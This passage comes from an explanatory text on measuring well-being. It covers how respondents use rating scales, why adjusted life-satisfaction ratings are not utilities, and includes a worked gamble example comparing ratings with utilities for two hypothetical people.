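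Some people also use only part of the scale. Barrington Leigh (2024) found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict which respondents restrict themselves to a few focal numbers. As a result, earlier research underestimated how much income adds to life satisfaction.

Even perfectly adjusted ratings might not be utilities. Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling their adjusted ratings "true" well-being because that would imply a normative status that needs further philosophical assumptions to defend. The adjustment only translates everyone's answers onto the average respondent's scale, so questions about circles can show that Ben uses large numbers, but not that he feels things intensely.

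Ratings can also conflict with choices between gambles. Suppose Ana's adjusted ratings are 90 for A, 50 for B and 40 for D. A 15% chance of A and otherwise D has an average rating of 47.5, which is less than B's 50. But her utilities for A, B and D are 10, 1 and 0, so the gamble is worth 1.5 to her and she prefers it to B. To respect her choices, a group could keep her utilities and use the ratings only to set their unit, by counting her gain from D to A as 50 points. Her scale factor would be 10/50, or 0.2. Ben is indifferent between D and A, so the group would have to use a different pair for him, such as D and B, and trust that a point means the same for him as for Ana.
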